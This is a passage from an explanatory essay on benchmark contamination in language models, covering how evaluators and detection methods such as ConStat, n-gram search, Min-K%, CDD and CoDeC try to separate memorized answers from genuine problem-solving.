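A low k would still help a defendant in practice, because a match is weak evidence of copying if the output was about as likely without access. A plaintiff with no other evidence should lose, but one with a log showing that the system retrieved and pasted the work could prove copying, whatever the probabilities. Vyas and colleagues argue that closeness to a work made without access is a stronger guarantee than a lack of substantial similarity, but they say that whether courts would accept it is an open question.

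At the filtration stage, courts consider what others could have written, but a ruling that a line is unprotected does not mean the defendant wrote it independently.

Lemley and Cooper expect US courts to treat a model as itself a copy of a book only if the book is straightforward to extract from it. This test concerns what the model can produce after training on the book, so the result does not show what the model would have written without that training.

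### Why evaluators may still ask it

An evaluator usually wants a score that predicts how a model will do on new problems. For that purpose, recalling an answer may not matter if the model would have solved the problem anyway.

Suppose a model gets 80 of 100 problems right, 60 by recalling the answers and 20 by working them out. If it would have solved 50 of those 60 without exposure, its score would have been 70, so recall inflated the result by 10 points. An evaluator who excluded the 60 recalled problems would be left with 20 correct out of 40, or 50 percent, which is 20 points too low. If the model could have solved only 10 of the 60, its score without exposure would have been 30. The original score would then be 50 points too high, and the score after exclusion 20 points too high.

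The evaluator can't observe whether the model would have solved 50 of those problems or 10. A recalled answer is not evidence that the model could have derived it, just as a copied exam answer doesn't show what the student knows. The evidence has to come from elsewhere, such as a model trained without the item or similar problems that are new to the model. It is reasonable to hypothesize that the model could have solved a problem anyway, but a developer who relies on that hypothesis should have to support it.

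For some items, both questions have the same answer. A model without exposure had very little chance of passing the SWE-bench Verified tests that required undisclosed names, such as `edit_only`. For a one-line fix, the answers can easily differ, and the matched comparison often can't show whether the model remembered the line. That matters less if the evaluator only needs an average score and has good evidence that the model can fix similar bugs.

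Whether a model memorized a specific answer matters more when the claim is about one achievement. If a developer announces that a model found a security flaw or proved a theorem by itself, evidence that it could have done so is not enough. The claim is about a single event, as in a copyright case, and it is false if the model took the result from its training data.

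## The view that contamination matters only where scores fail to generalize

An evaluator who only wants an average score may not need to know which answers a model remembered. *ConStat* (Dekoninck, Müller and Vechev, 2024) defines contamination by its effect, as benchmark performance that is artificially inflated and does not generalize. By this definition, a model that trained on the whole test but does equally well on comparable new items is not contaminated. A model can also be contaminated without training on any test items, for example if its developers tried many versions and kept the one with the best score.

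Dekoninck and colleagues give practical reasons for the change. Training data from the whole internet probably contains something close to almost any task, so it is hard to say where contamination begins. Developers often argue that leaked items have a negligible effect on scores, and finding those items in the training data doesn't show whether they are right. A dishonest developer can also evade a search for copied text, but can evade a test of generalization only by making the model better at the new items too.

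Another option is to give no credit for leaked items. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) let four base models (models without post-training) keep writing after they had answered a benchmark question. It counted a test item as leaked if a model wrote out the item and its reference answer without having been given either. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base did this for 96 percent of HumanEval, a set of short programming problems. Marking those problems wrong cuts its score from 100 to 3.66 percent. The leak is hard to dispute, but giving no credit for recalled answers can make a score far too low. Testing the model on new problems of the same kind would give a better estimate of how well it programs.

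### How ConStat works

Comparing a model's scores on two tests is fair only if the tests are equally hard, which they rarely are. ConStat corrects for difficulty by looking at how other models do on both:

1. Choose a reference benchmark that resembles the original, and a set of reference models. Dekoninck and colleagues started with 20 models and added one that guesses at random.
2. Run the reference models on both benchmarks. Pair the lowest score on one with the lowest on the other, the second lowest with the second lowest, and so on, then fit a smooth curve through the pairs.
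3. Use the curve to convert the suspected model's score on the reference benchmark into an expected score on the original. The excess is its actual score minus the expected one.
4. Redraw the reference models and the test items at random many times, with repeats allowed, and recalculate the excess each time. The spread of these results shows how much of the excess could be chance.

In the paper's illustration, a model scores 60 percent on the reference benchmark and 72 percent on the original. Suppose five reference models scored 20, 35, 50, 60 and 75 percent on the reference benchmark, and 10, 20, 30, 37 and 55 percent on the original (scores invented to fit the illustration). A score of 60 on the reference benchmark then corresponds to 37 on the original, so the model's excess is 35 points. Subtracting 60 from 72 would give 12 points, which does not account for the original being harder.

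The last step gives a lower bound on the excess:

95% lower bound = 2 × excess − 95th percentile of the recalculated excesses

If that percentile were 48, the bound would be 70 − 48 = 22 points. The p-value is the smallest error rate at which the bound still reaches zero, or a higher threshold if the evaluator has chosen one. In the illustration, the p-value is 0.01 percent.

The choice of reference benchmark determines what kind of failure the test can detect.

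| Type of contamination | Reference benchmark | What an excess suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Syntax-specific | The same items, reworded | The model depends on the exact wording |
| Sample-specific | New items of the same kind | The gain does not extend to new items |
| Benchmark-specific | Another benchmark for the same task | The gain does not extend beyond this benchmark |

Dekoninck and colleagues tested ConStat on 61 models that they had deliberately contaminated. It detected sample-specific contamination in 98 percent of them. The best of five rival methods detected it in 71 percent, even after tuning on clean items that an outsider would not normally have. ConStat also estimated the size of the effect accurately. The researchers measured the true size by training each model on only half of a benchmark and comparing its scores on the two halves.

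They found no syntax-specific contamination among the reference models, but they did find four cases of sample-specific contamination. For example, Mistral 7B scored 39 percent on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, about 8 points more than expected.

Benchmark-specific results are harder to interpret, because a score can fail to carry over to another benchmark for reasons unrelated to contamination. Microsoft's Phi-2 scored 36 points higher on GSM8K than its score on MathQA, another math benchmark, would predict. GSM8K let the model write out its reasoning, while MathQA required an immediate choice among options. Dekoninck and colleagues suspect that this difference explains the gap, since Phi-2's training emphasized reasoning.

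ConStat also measures inflation only relative to the reference models. If leaks have raised every reference model's score by 10 points, a model that gained the same 10 points will appear uncontaminated.

### Fresh items

Recurring contests supply new problems that their organizers have already checked. In *MathArena*, Balunovic, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025) run models on mathematics contests within hours or days of each event. To check whether scores on older problems were inflated, they compared model scores on the 2024 and 2025 AIME, using human contestants much as ConStat uses reference models. If contestants at a given percentile scored 5 points higher in 2024 than in 2025, a model at that level should too.

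Many models beat that expectation on the 2024 AIME by 10 to 20 points, and Alibaba's QwQ-32B-Preview beat it by about 40. The gap was much smaller on HMMT, a less prominent contest, which fits the idea that leaks caused the AIME gap. But each AIME has only 30 problems, and a change that makes a contest harder for teenagers may not make it harder for a model by the same amount.

Such comparisons can be erratic without a correction for difficulty. *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (2025) scored three models on olympiad problems from before and after each model's training cutoff. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 1.01 points higher (out of 7) on the older problems. All three models did better on older problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, but results for some other contests were mixed or reversed. The paper suggests that differences in difficulty are partly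 responsible.

In *AssayBench* (2026), a benchmark built from published biological screens, models did worse on the newest items. For Gemini 3 Pro, most of the apparent effect of a screen's age disappeared once the analysis controlled for how often the screen had been cited. This is consistent with memorization, because a model has probably read more about a much-cited screen. However, much-cited screens may also have clearer results that are easier to predict. The strongest models kept their lead on the newest items, which suggests that memorization is not the only source of their advantage.

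Whether an item is fresh depends on the model. *Seirênes* (2026) treats AIME 2025 as a check on contamination for a Qwen model released in September 2024 but not for those released in August 2025. It also warns that a newly released benchmark may contain older problems. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) describes the 2026 contests that MathArena has since added.

Even a new contest can contain problems that someone has already posed. Balunovic and colleagues searched the web for earlier versions of contest problems and found similar ones for 8 of the 30 problems in AIME 2025 and 1 of the 30 in HMMT 2025. The first AIME problem asks in which bases 17 divides 97. In base b, those numerals equal b + 7 and 9b + 7, and a question on the website Quora asks in what bases b + 7 divides 9b + 7. The match may be a coincidence, since short number puzzles leave little room for variety, but a model that had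 memorized an answer to the Quora question could recall it for the AIME problem. Balunovic and colleagues found that the matches were mostly easier problems and did not affect the overall results.

### Altered variants

Evaluators who can't wait for new problems can modify existing ones. *VeRA* (Cheng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to turn each problem into a small program with three parts: a question template with blanks, a generator that fills them with valid values, and a routine that computes the answer. For a problem in which Alice has 5 apples and gives 2 to Bob, the generator picks new names and numbers, and the routine subtracts. Given the original values, the program must produce the known answer.

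Sixteen models averaged 84.46 percent accuracy on the original AIME 2024 problems and 70.25 percent on two variants of each problem. Every model did worse on the variants. The drop was half as large for AIME 2025, which had been public for less time.

If the variants are harder than the originals, a drop like this does not show that a model was familiar with the originals. Cheng and colleagues also made harder versions of 14 AIME 2024 problems, and average accuracy fell from 84.91 to 58.57 percent. The loss of familiar problems may have contributed to that drop, but the result still shows that rewriting a problem can easily lower a model's score by more than the amount attributed to contamination.

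To rule out the possibility that the ordinary variants were harder than the originals, Cheng and colleagues put two other benchmarks through the same process. Accuracy hardly changed on GSM8K, which is widely available but easy. GSM8K is a weak control, because models that solve nearly all of its problems can handle slightly harder numbers too. Beyond-AIME is a better control, because its problems are at least as hard as AIME's but much less widely circulated. Accuracy on it also stayed essentially unchanged, although 11 of its 100 "variants" were restatements of the original. If changing the numbers generally made hard problems harder, accuracy on Beyond-AIME should have fallen too.

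Some doubt remains about individual problems. In two examples, a model solved the original but failed the variant because it carried over a feature of the original solution that no longer applied. The model may have recalled a published solution, or it may have taken a plausible shortcut that works for the original numbers, which it could do without having seen the problem.

Coding variants have a similar problem. MaxxBench modifies the requirements or starting code of 89 tasks from the DeepSWE benchmark, for instance by requiring lowercase filenames. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* repeated the comparison and found drops of 13.3 points for DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and 15.8 for Kimi-K3.1-Pro. It takes the drops as signs of overfitting but has no equivalent of Beyond-AIME to show that the modified tasks are not simply harder. *Learned or Memorized?* (2026), which measures how sensitive code models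 are to altered inputs, concedes that its method cannot always separate memorization from generalization.

Variants can also be too similar to the originals. Balunovic and colleagues object that altered problems still rely on the same reasoning, so a model that learned the method from a published solution can apply it to the new numbers. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) similarly argues that paraphrasing a question counters verbatim memorization, but that detecting what it calls distributed memorization requires genuinely new material.

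### Semantic duplicates in Olmo 3's training data

If training data contains many problems like those in a benchmark, even new items may not reveal inflated scores. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) investigated this in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* by searching the public training data of Olmo 3 for semantic duplicates, meaning training examples equivalent in content to a test item but worded differently.

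They converted each passage into a list of numbers representing its content, then used a computer to find the closest matches to each test item. The search covered all of the post-training data and 1 percent of the earlier training data. They then used a language model to identify which matches were real duplicates. This process found at least one duplicate for every problem in MBPP, a set of basic Python exercises, and for 76 percent of problems from the programming contest site CodeForces. The CodeForces figure is a lower bound, because the search was partial and the model missed some duplicates that human readers recognized.

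Developers' standard filters for removing test items mostly look for shared strings of text. None of the filters Spiesberger and colleagues tried removed more than 6.5 percent of the duplicates. They also found exact copies of at least 49.5 percent of ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles, in the data for one post-training stage. Olmo's developers had reported scores on ZebraLogic and have since fixed the error.

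The exact copies are leaks, but the semantic duplicates may not be. Spiesberger and colleagues count a training example as a semantic duplicate if learning to solve it would be enough to solve the test item, even if it poses a more general problem. One MBPP exercise asks for a function that flattens a nested list, and the matching training example does this by a different method. Programmers often need to flatten lists, so someone could have written that code without seeing MBPP. A semantic duplicate therefore does not show that anyone copied the test, because the people who wrote the training data can arrive at the same solution independently, just as a model can.

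To find out whether such material inflates scores, Spiesberger and colleagues fine-tuned Olmo 3 on copies or duplicates of half a benchmark, then tested it on both halves and on a related benchmark. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Training examples | Before | After, practiced half | After, other half | Related benchmark, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR, exact copies | 66.0 | 87.9 | 87.3 | 28.3, 27.7 |
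| MuSR, most heavily altered duplicates | 66.0 | 87.5 | 87.9 | 28.3, 29.8 |
| ZebraLogic, exact copies | 36.9 | 48.4 | 43.4 | 50.1, 49.5 |
| ZebraLogic, paraphrases | 36.9 | 39.2 | 36.2 | 50.1, 49.3 |
| MBPP, exact copies | 46.4 | 63.0 | 48.8 | 55.3, 49.2 |
| MBPP, semantic duplicates | 46.4 | 55.1 | 53.6 | 55.3, 67.0 |

The clearest result is for MuSR, a benchmark of reasoning problems in story form, such as murder mysteries. Training on half of the problems raised accuracy on the other half by about 21 points, as much as on the half used for training. Training on passages that only resembled MuSR problems in content barely helped. Spiesberger and colleagues call this pattern shallow generalization, because the gain extends to new items from the same benchmark but not to a related one.

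The other two benchmarks fit the pattern less well. Paraphrased ZebraLogic puzzles hardly helped, and many of the "unseen" puzzles were already in Olmo 3's training data. Duplicates of MBPP also raised accuracy on HumanEval by nearly 12 points, so at least some of what the model learned extended beyond MBPP.

In a further experiment, the researchers mixed duplicates of problems from one half of MuSR into ordinary training data. For each problem, they added four duplicates per 10,000 examples, a rate they considered realistic. Three models trained on this mix scored 10 to 11 points higher on the other half of MuSR than versions trained on clean data. For Olmo 3, part of that gap arose because the clean version got worse during training. Olmo 3's data contained no natural duplicates of MuSR, so the researchers took the rate from MBPP. The experiment therefore does not show that published MuSR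 scores are inflated.

The evidence that gains on one benchmark do not extend to others is also fairly weak, as Spiesberger and colleagues acknowledge. Olmo 3 scored 28 percent on TrueDetective, the benchmark they paired with MuSR, where random guessing would score about 24 percent. A test that is nearly impossible for a model will show little improvement even if the model has become better at reasoning. They paired ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles, with a benchmark of science questions.

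### Why fresh items can miss inflation

These results are a problem for anyone who treats success on new items as proof that a score is sound. After training on exact copies, the fine-tuned model's scores on the two halves of MuSR differ by 0.6 points, so an evaluator who compared them would see no sign of contamination, although the model's accuracy had risen by more than 20 points. ConStat's sample-specific test would probably miss this gain too, because the training would also raise scores on new items of the same kind. ConStat's good validation results don't answer this concern, because the validation used the gap between the practiced and unpracticed halves as the true effect, which leaves out any gain the two halves share.

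New contests may have the same weakness. A model that has practiced on decades of AIME problems may be better prepared for the next AIME than for other mathematics of similar difficulty. Balunovic and colleagues found that models rank similarly on the AIME, HMMT and CMIMC contests, with correlations above 0.8, so the models' skills aren't confined to one contest. But if every developer trains heavily on contest problems, that training could inflate all the scores without changing the ranking much.

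A more distant reference benchmark can reveal score inflation that spreads across similar items, but its results are harder to interpret, as the comparison between GSM8K and MathQA showed. Spiesberger and colleagues recommend also reporting a related benchmark on which the model scores well above chance.

### Contamination or learning?

A student who studies with past exam papers and then passes a new one has usually learned something. The same argument applies to a model that practices on MBPP-like exercises and then solves new ones. It has no stored copy of the new answers, so it must have derived them. If customers want short Python functions, the practice makes the model more useful, and the score still predicts how well it will do. The gain on HumanEval supports this view. Spiesberger and colleagues consider a broader version of the objection, that developers may not need models that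 can handle unfamiliar tasks if training can make all common tasks familiar.

Those who call such practice contamination reply that benchmarks are usually used to support broader claims. MuSR is supposed to measure reasoning, and a model that gets good at one style of murder mystery may not reason better about anything else. Song, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education*, distinguish "exam-oriented competence" from the ability to handle genuinely unseen tasks, and argue that a benchmark score mixes the two. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* uses the word "benchmaxxing" for optimizing toward a benchmark without training on its test items. Spiesberger and colleagues accept the objection about familiar tasks, but think developers who take that approach should say so. They also doubt that even perfect performance on familiar kinds of problems is the same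 as being able to handle new ones.

Song and colleagues' test for contamination is less convincing than their distinction. They had copies of a model rewrite 100 multiple-choice questions, deleting some information and adding noise, then gave the combined versions to the same model to answer. Some models did better this way than with a single faithful version. Song and colleagues think the fragments had reactivated memories of the test, but several rewrites can also help by filling in each other's gaps or drawing attention to something useful.

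Both answers can be right about the same model, because they depend on what the score is supposed to predict. If the developer claims only that the model can write short Python functions, practice on short Python exercises doesn't inflate the score, but it does if the developer claims general programming ability and the gain doesn't carry over to larger programs. The evaluator has to decide what range of problems the claim covers and draw new items from all of it. New murder mysteries in the style of MuSR would not be enough to test a claim about reasoning.

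## Which detection methods ignore convergence

A detection method ignores convergence if a predictable answer can set it off in a model that never saw the test. Several popular methods have this weakness, because they treat fluent or confident reproduction as a sign of memory. Others avoid it by testing the model on something nobody could work out, such as the order in which a benchmark lists its questions. (ConStat and similar tests compare scores, so the wording of an answer can't set them off.)

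### Searching the training data

N-gram search looks for runs of text that a test item shares with the training data. OpenAI's researchers audited GPT-3 this way in 2020, and the method remains the standard check for anyone who has the data. *Infini-gram mini* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a search engine that covers 46 terabytes of mostly web text. The researchers used it to check 24 benchmarks, calling a question "dirty" if at least 80 percent of its 50-character stretches, each starting at a new word, appeared somewhere in the text. Of the MMLU questions they sampled, 27.7 percent were dirty when checked against DCLM-baseline, a large public training set.

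Xu and colleagues then had a language model sort the dirty questions from all the benchmarks by what the matching documents contained.

| Matching documents contained | DCLM-baseline | Web crawl, January 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| The question and its answer, as in the benchmark | 82.6% | 58% |
| The question, with the answer in other words | 2.1% | 6.2% |
| The question without the answer | 10.9% | 30.2% |
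| Unrelated text (a false alarm) | 1% | 3% |

Convergence causes few false alarms here because the search was for questions, and two people seldom write the same long question by accident. The exceptions were very short questions, such as "Where do you buy vegetables?", which came from a benchmark of everyday knowledge and matched a line in an unrelated dialogue. A search for answers would be much less reliable, since an answer like `age >= 18` appears in many programs unrelated to any benchmark.

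A long match shows that the text was in the data searched. It doesn't show that a model retained or used the text, or even that the document's text came from the benchmark. Xu and colleagues traced some matches to quizzes that reused benchmark items and to papers that quoted them, but others to web pages that the benchmark's creators had taken their questions from.

A search that finds no match establishes less than one that does. The engine finds only exact, case-sensitive matches, so it misses the reworded duplicates that Spiesberger and colleagues found in Olmo 3's data. The text searched may also differ from the text a developer trained on. Only one of 500 SWE-bench problems was dirty in the January 2025 crawl, although the whole benchmark is public. And outsiders can't search the data of the models they most want to check. Fu, Uzuner and colleagues (2024) found in *Does Data Contamination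 Detection Work (Well) for LLMs?* that none of the top ten models on one leaderboard had disclosed its training data as of October 2024.

### The November 2026 audit of partial prompts

Partial-prompt tests can be run on any model that will continue a text, without access to its training data. In November 2026 Anand, a researcher at Meta, published an audit of how often these tests are wrong. The audit covered seven open models from four families: Qwen2.5, Qwen3, Olmo 3, and DeepSeek's R1-Distill models, which DeepSeek made by fine-tuning Qwen2.5-Math. Anand gave each model the first 40, 60 or 80 percent of every MATH-500 problem to continue. The test flagged a problem if the continuation scored at least 0.75 on ROUGE-L, which measures shared word sequences.

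The number of flags depended heavily on how much text the models had left to write. The table gives the share of problems flagged for two of the models after a 60 percent cut.

| Words left | Problems | Qwen2.5-7B | Olmo 3 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 or fewer | 178 | 31.5% | 11.8% |
| 9 to 14 | 162 | 22.8% | 9.3% |
| 15 to 24 | 105 | 16.2% | 3.8% |
| 25 or more | 55 | 5.5% | 0% |

Across the seven models, endings of eight words or fewer produced 49 to 73 percent of flags. Memorization alone could produce some of this pattern, because a model is more likely to make a mistake when recalling longer text. So Anand also ran the test on 60 problems from the 2025 and 2026 AIME. All seven models were released before the 2026 contest, but three may have seen the 2025 problems.

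With exact matching, the test produced no false positives at a 40 or 60 percent cut. At 80 percent, it flagged 8.6 percent of the model–problem pairs, and 6.2 percent on the 2026 contest alone. ROUGE-L had higher false-positive rates, 2.1 percent at the 60 percent cut and 13.1 percent at the 80 percent cut. AIME problems typically end with a short request such as "Find m+n", which may be all that a model shown the first 80 percent has to supply.

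Stock phrases like that were a small part of the problem. Before running the main experiment, Anand predicted that wording shared across MATH-500 would explain at least 30 percent of the flags. To check, he measured how well each continuation matched the endings of *other* problems of similar length. Shared wording explained only 21 percent of the 384 flags at the 60 percent cut. Most of the short endings were predictable from their own problem, for example because the last words restated a quantity that the opening had defined. Deleting boilerplate would therefore not fix the test.

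Anand had more success comparing across model families. He kept a flag only if models from other families had a median score below 0.5 on the same problem, because an ending anyone could predict would be easy for them too. This reduced Olmo 3's flags from 8.0 to 1.6 percent of problems. Qwen2.5-7B's fell from 22.6 to 11.4 percent, and the reduced figure varied little with the cut (9.8 percent at a 40 percent cut and 12.0 percent at an 80 percent cut). Models outside the Qwen2.5 family stayed between 0.2 and 3.4 percent. Wu and colleagues' finding about Qwen2.5 therefore holds up under the audit, particularly as it rested on exact matches at a 60 percent cut. However, if every family has memorized a problem, this calibration will discard the evidence.

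The test may also miss contamination. Qwen2.5-Math-7B recalled much of MATH-500 in Wu and colleagues' experiment, but the R1-Distill model built from it showed almost no recall. Anand suggests that such a model may keep the benefit of contamination while losing the word-for-word recall that the test measures. He calls the result consistent with missed contamination but not proof of it, because the studies he draws on did not examine models built this way.

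He recommends cutting the text no later than 60 percent of the way through and leaving at least 15 words to complete. Those rules are sensible for mathematics problems, but they exclude most one-line bug fixes.

### Naming the benchmark

Guided completion, which Golchin and Surdeanu introduced in 2023, adds a control for endings that a model can infer from the start of an item. The evaluator gives the model the start twice, once with the benchmark's name and once with a general instruction, and checks whether the completion matches the original better when the name is included. An ending that follows from the opening should be about as easy to produce both times, so it shouldn't trigger the test. The comparison is valid only if the name doesn't help a model that never saw the item, which can fail when a benchmark has a distinctive style. For example, a model that is familiar with the AIME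 in general may write "Find m+n" because the prompt names the AIME.

A more practical difficulty is that current chat models may not try to continue the text they are given. *KMMMU* (2026), a Korean exam benchmark, gave three frontier models the first 35 percent of each question and its image, with and without the exam's name and year. The models usually didn't attempt a faithful continuation. The paper concludes only that the test gave no strong evidence of memorized questions. This result does little to rule out memorization, because a model may remember a question it declines to continue.

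### Low perplexity and Min-K%

If an evaluator can see the probabilities a model assigns, there is no need to wait for it to write anything. Perplexity measures how surprising a text is to the model on average, and Min-K% looks only at the most surprising words:

perplexity = e^(−average log probability per token)

Min-K% = average log probability of the K percent least likely tokens

Suppose a ten-token comment contains nine tokens with a probability of 0.9 and the name "Marta" with a probability of 0.01. Its perplexity is 1.74, and its Min-20% score, the average log-probability of its two least likely tokens, is −2.36. If memorization raises the name's probability to 0.8, perplexity falls to 1.12 and Min-20% rises to −0.16. Min-K% is the better measure here because it focuses on the name, which the context doesn't determine. But both methods rely on the assumption that some threshold separates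 seen text from unseen text. After a bug report about 18-year-olds, every token in `age >= 18` is likely, so both methods would classify it as memorized even if the model had never seen it.

These methods date from before 2025 and have performed poorly on text from general training data. Fu and colleagues reviewed 47 papers on detection and tested three common assumptions. The methods were close to random guessing at telling which texts a model had seen in its main training. Other researchers they cite got similar results when the seen and unseen texts came from the same collection. Earlier successes may have come from comparing Wikipedia articles about older and newer events, which differ in more than whether the model saw them.

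Light contamination is especially hard to detect. In *Correcting test set contamination by spiking the training data*, both average loss (the logarithm of perplexity) and Min-K% ranked a lightly contaminated item above a clean one only about 55 percent of the time, where 50 percent is chance.

*Dataset inference* pools these weak signals, combining perplexity, Min-K% and similar measures over a thousand or more items, and compares the result with a set the model hasn't seen. *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing* (Zarzecki, Dubiński and Cygert, 2026) tested it on three sizes of OLMo 2, whose developers disclose their training data. It correctly detected the training questions of GSM8K. But it also flagged the training questions of MMLU and DROP, a reading benchmark, in all three models, although the developers had not trained on either. It may have flagged them only because they differ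 in style or difficulty from the test questions used for comparison.

A variant replaces the unseen text with an imitation written by another model. When that model had only as much text to learn from as a typical benchmark contains, its imitation was so poor that a simple classifier could usually tell it from the real text without using the suspected model. When it had far more text, the imitation improved, and correct results rose from 12 to 23 out of 32.

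Zarzecki and colleagues found that three detection methods gave the right answer in 201 of 335 cases across 25 models. *When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?* (2026) points out that critics often confuse two reasons for such failures: an audit may be too small to find real contamination, or its comparison texts may differ in content from the suspected ones. Only the second is a failure to account for convergence. Collecting more items doesn't fix it and increases the statistical confidence in the false alarm.

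### Repeated outputs

Contamination Detection via output Distribution, or CDD, appeared in 2024 and needs only a model's text. It assumes that a model working out an answer will vary its wording from one attempt to the next, while a model with a stored answer will keep repeating it. Sela (2026), in *No Memorization, No Detection*, sets out the steps:

1. Have the model answer once with no randomness, always taking the most likely token.
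2. Have it answer 50 more times with some randomness.
3. Count how many of the 50 are within a small number of edits of the first answer, at most 5 percent of the length of the longest answer.
4. Flag the item if that share exceeds a threshold, which was 1 percent in the original version.

With 50 samples, a single close repeat is 2 percent, which is enough for a flag. If an unexposed model has a 10 percent chance of coming that close on each attempt, the chance of at least one repeat is 1 − 0.9⁵⁰, or 99.5 percent. A model that writes `age >= 18` four times out of five would almost always be flagged.

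CDD also doesn't use the benchmark's answer. It compares the model's outputs with each other, so it measures certainty, and a model can be certain because the task is easy. This makes CDD the method most likely to mistake convergence on short answers for memorization.

Sela tested for the opposite error, missing items the model has seen, by fine-tuning models of 70 to 410 million parameters on known test items. For the largest model, CDD did clearly better than chance in only 7 of 27 conditions, compared with 26 for perplexity and 25 for Min-K%. When the model had seen the items once, CDD was always at or near chance. When fine-tuning changed very few parameters, CDD could miss items the model had seen ten times, because the model had learned from them without its answers settling into one wording.

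Perplexity did well here partly because the clean items were chosen at random from the same benchmark, and Sela set the threshold using items known to be clean or contaminated. An outside evaluator usually has neither advantage. CDD was also unlikely to produce false positives on the clean items, since small models that can't do the arithmetic rarely write the same long solution twice. The result doesn't show whether CDD would wrongly flag a strong model's answers to easy problems.

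### Testing what nobody could derive

Some methods ignore the answer and test for details that a model would have no reason to know unless it had seen the test. The fictitious listings in Rural's telephone directory revealed copying in the same way, because Feist could only have gotten them from Rural.

One good example is the order of a benchmark's items. In 2023, Oren and colleagues proposed comparing the probability a model assigns to the items in their published order with the probability it assigns to shuffled versions. Every version contains the same questions and answers, so a predictable answer raises the probability of every version equally. Without exposure to the benchmark, the chance that a model rates the published order as more probable than all of 99 shuffles is 1 in 100, by the same ranking argument as in the conformal test.

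This holds only if all orders of the items are equally natural. Fu and colleagues doubt that they are for coding and reasoning tasks, and a benchmark that runs from easy to hard would clearly violate this assumption. The test also gives no information about individual items. A developer could defeat it by shuffling the file before training, without removing any questions.

Another method hides one of the wrong options in a multiple-choice question and asks the model to fill it in. Some wrong options are much easier to guess than others. One benchmark question asks for the best unit for the distance between galaxies and offers the meter, the kilometer, the light-year and the astronomical unit. A model that had never seen the question could easily supply "kilometer". Another question asks what a red-tailed hawk is most likely to swoop down on and offers an eagle, a cow, a gecko and a deer,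 but few people would guess "cow" if that option were hidden.

*Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* used this kind of probe on 513 MMLU questions and six models in 2026, and flagged 72.5 percent on average. The paper's text search had found only 13.8 percent of the same questions contaminated. DeepSeek-R1 partly reconstructed the missing text in 76.6 percent of cases but never reproduced it exactly, which the paper interprets as "distributed memorization". That may be right for some questions, but test writers choose wrong options that resemble the right one, so a model that knows the subject should often come close. Exact matches on odd options would be much better evidence of memorization.

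An evaluator can also show the model an original passage among several paraphrases and ask which is the original. With four choices, a model that has never seen the passages should be right 25 percent of the time, and would get 40 or more out of 100 right by luck in fewer than one in 1,000 such tests. One correct answer could easily be luck, so Fu and colleagues class this as a test for whole datasets. The paraphrases must be as convincing as the original. If another language model wrote them, the human-written passage may stand out even to a model that has never seen it. The test hardly applies to a one-line fix such as `age >= 18`, which has no natural paraphrase.

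Canary strings, long random codes that benchmark developers put in their files, are the closest thing to a planted entry. A code of 32 random hexadecimal digits has about 3 × 10³⁸ possible values, so a model that can produce it has been exposed to it somewhere. Watermarks work similarly. Developers insert special strings in the data and later check whether a model assigns them unusually high probability.

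A canary's weakness is that it is usually separate from the questions, whereas Rural's fictitious entries were among the listings that Feist copied. A model can learn the canary from a web page that discusses the benchmark, and a copy of the questions on a homework site won't contain it. A model that can't reproduce the canary may therefore still have been trained on the questions.

Random choices within the items would be harder to separate from them. *Excess Separability* (2026) proposes something close to this, which is to release every benchmark with a matched twin. If the authors assign items to the benchmark or its twin at random, later auditors have a comparison set that differs from the benchmark only by chance. The proposal is cheap when someone is building a benchmark and expensive afterward. ARC, HellaSwag, MATH and MMLU all lack a twin. (The twin would also have to stay out of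 training data, or it would stop being a control.)

### Mistakes in the answer key

Accidental errors in a benchmark's answer key can also reveal copying, because a model that works out the answer should get a different one from the key.

*English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* (2026) reports on a test that asks which dictionary sense a word has in a sentence. Lexicographers corrected 211 of its 4,861 labels. In a sentence about companies winning stakes in auctioned fields, the published label for "fields" was a piece of land cleared of trees, and the lexicographers changed it to an area with something valuable underneath. GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Fable 5 all chose the corrected sense. Across the corrected items, Gemini and Claude scored 65 to 76 points higher with the new labels than with the old ones. Models reciting the published labels would have scored higher with the old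 ones.

The result doesn't fully rule out memorization. The lexicographers reviewed only items where a panel built around GPT-5.5 had disputed the label, so they would seldom have seen wrong labels that the models had memorized.

Older systems, trained on hand-labeled sentences, gained less than a point from the same corrections, and one called SANDWiCH lost 0.9 points. Its answers matched the old mistakes more often than the corrections. It could have learned these mistakes without seeing the test, because the same kinds occur in the data used to train such systems. Retraining the older systems on corrected data closed about half of their gap to the best language models.

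### CoDeC

Contamination Detection via Context, or CoDeC, tests for familiarity with a whole dataset. Zawalski, Boubdir and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Data Contamination in LLMs via In-Context Learning*, start from the idea that examples help a newcomer most. They measure how confidently a model predicts an item, then put another item from the same dataset in front of it and measure again:

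CoDeC score = share of items that the model predicts less confidently after seeing another item

An unseen dataset should get a low score, because the added example gives the model new information about the dataset. If the model has already memorized the dataset, the example adds nothing new and may disrupt recall. Zawalski and colleagues treat scores above 80 percent as a warning sign. Most unseen datasets score below 20 percent, though a few reach 60.

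A dictated answer has little direct effect on the score because it is equally predictable in both measurements, which is an advantage over perplexity. However, the score reflects only the direction of a change, not its size. If a model is already almost certain of an item, its confidence can hardly rise, and trivial fluctuations might decide whether the item counts.

In the original CoDeC experiments, a training dataset outscored an unseen one 99.9 percent of the time. But the unseen datasets were newer than the training data, so they also differed in content. When Zarzecki and colleagues compared training text with held-out text from the same four sources, CoDeC flagged both in every case. They also tested three OLMo 2 models. CoDeC flagged the GSM8K training questions in one model and flagged the test questions in two, although the developers had held those questions back.

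Zawalski and colleagues found that training a model on some MMLU questions raised its CoDeC score for others it had never seen, and they acknowledge that a high score does not prove that a dataset was in the training data. CoDeC is therefore better at detecting the broad familiarity that Spiesberger and colleagues produced with MuSR than at showing that a model memorized an answer.

The table applies the same questions to all of these methods.

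| Method | What it measures | What it assumes of an unexposed model | Would a dictated or stock answer set it off? |
|---|---|---|---|
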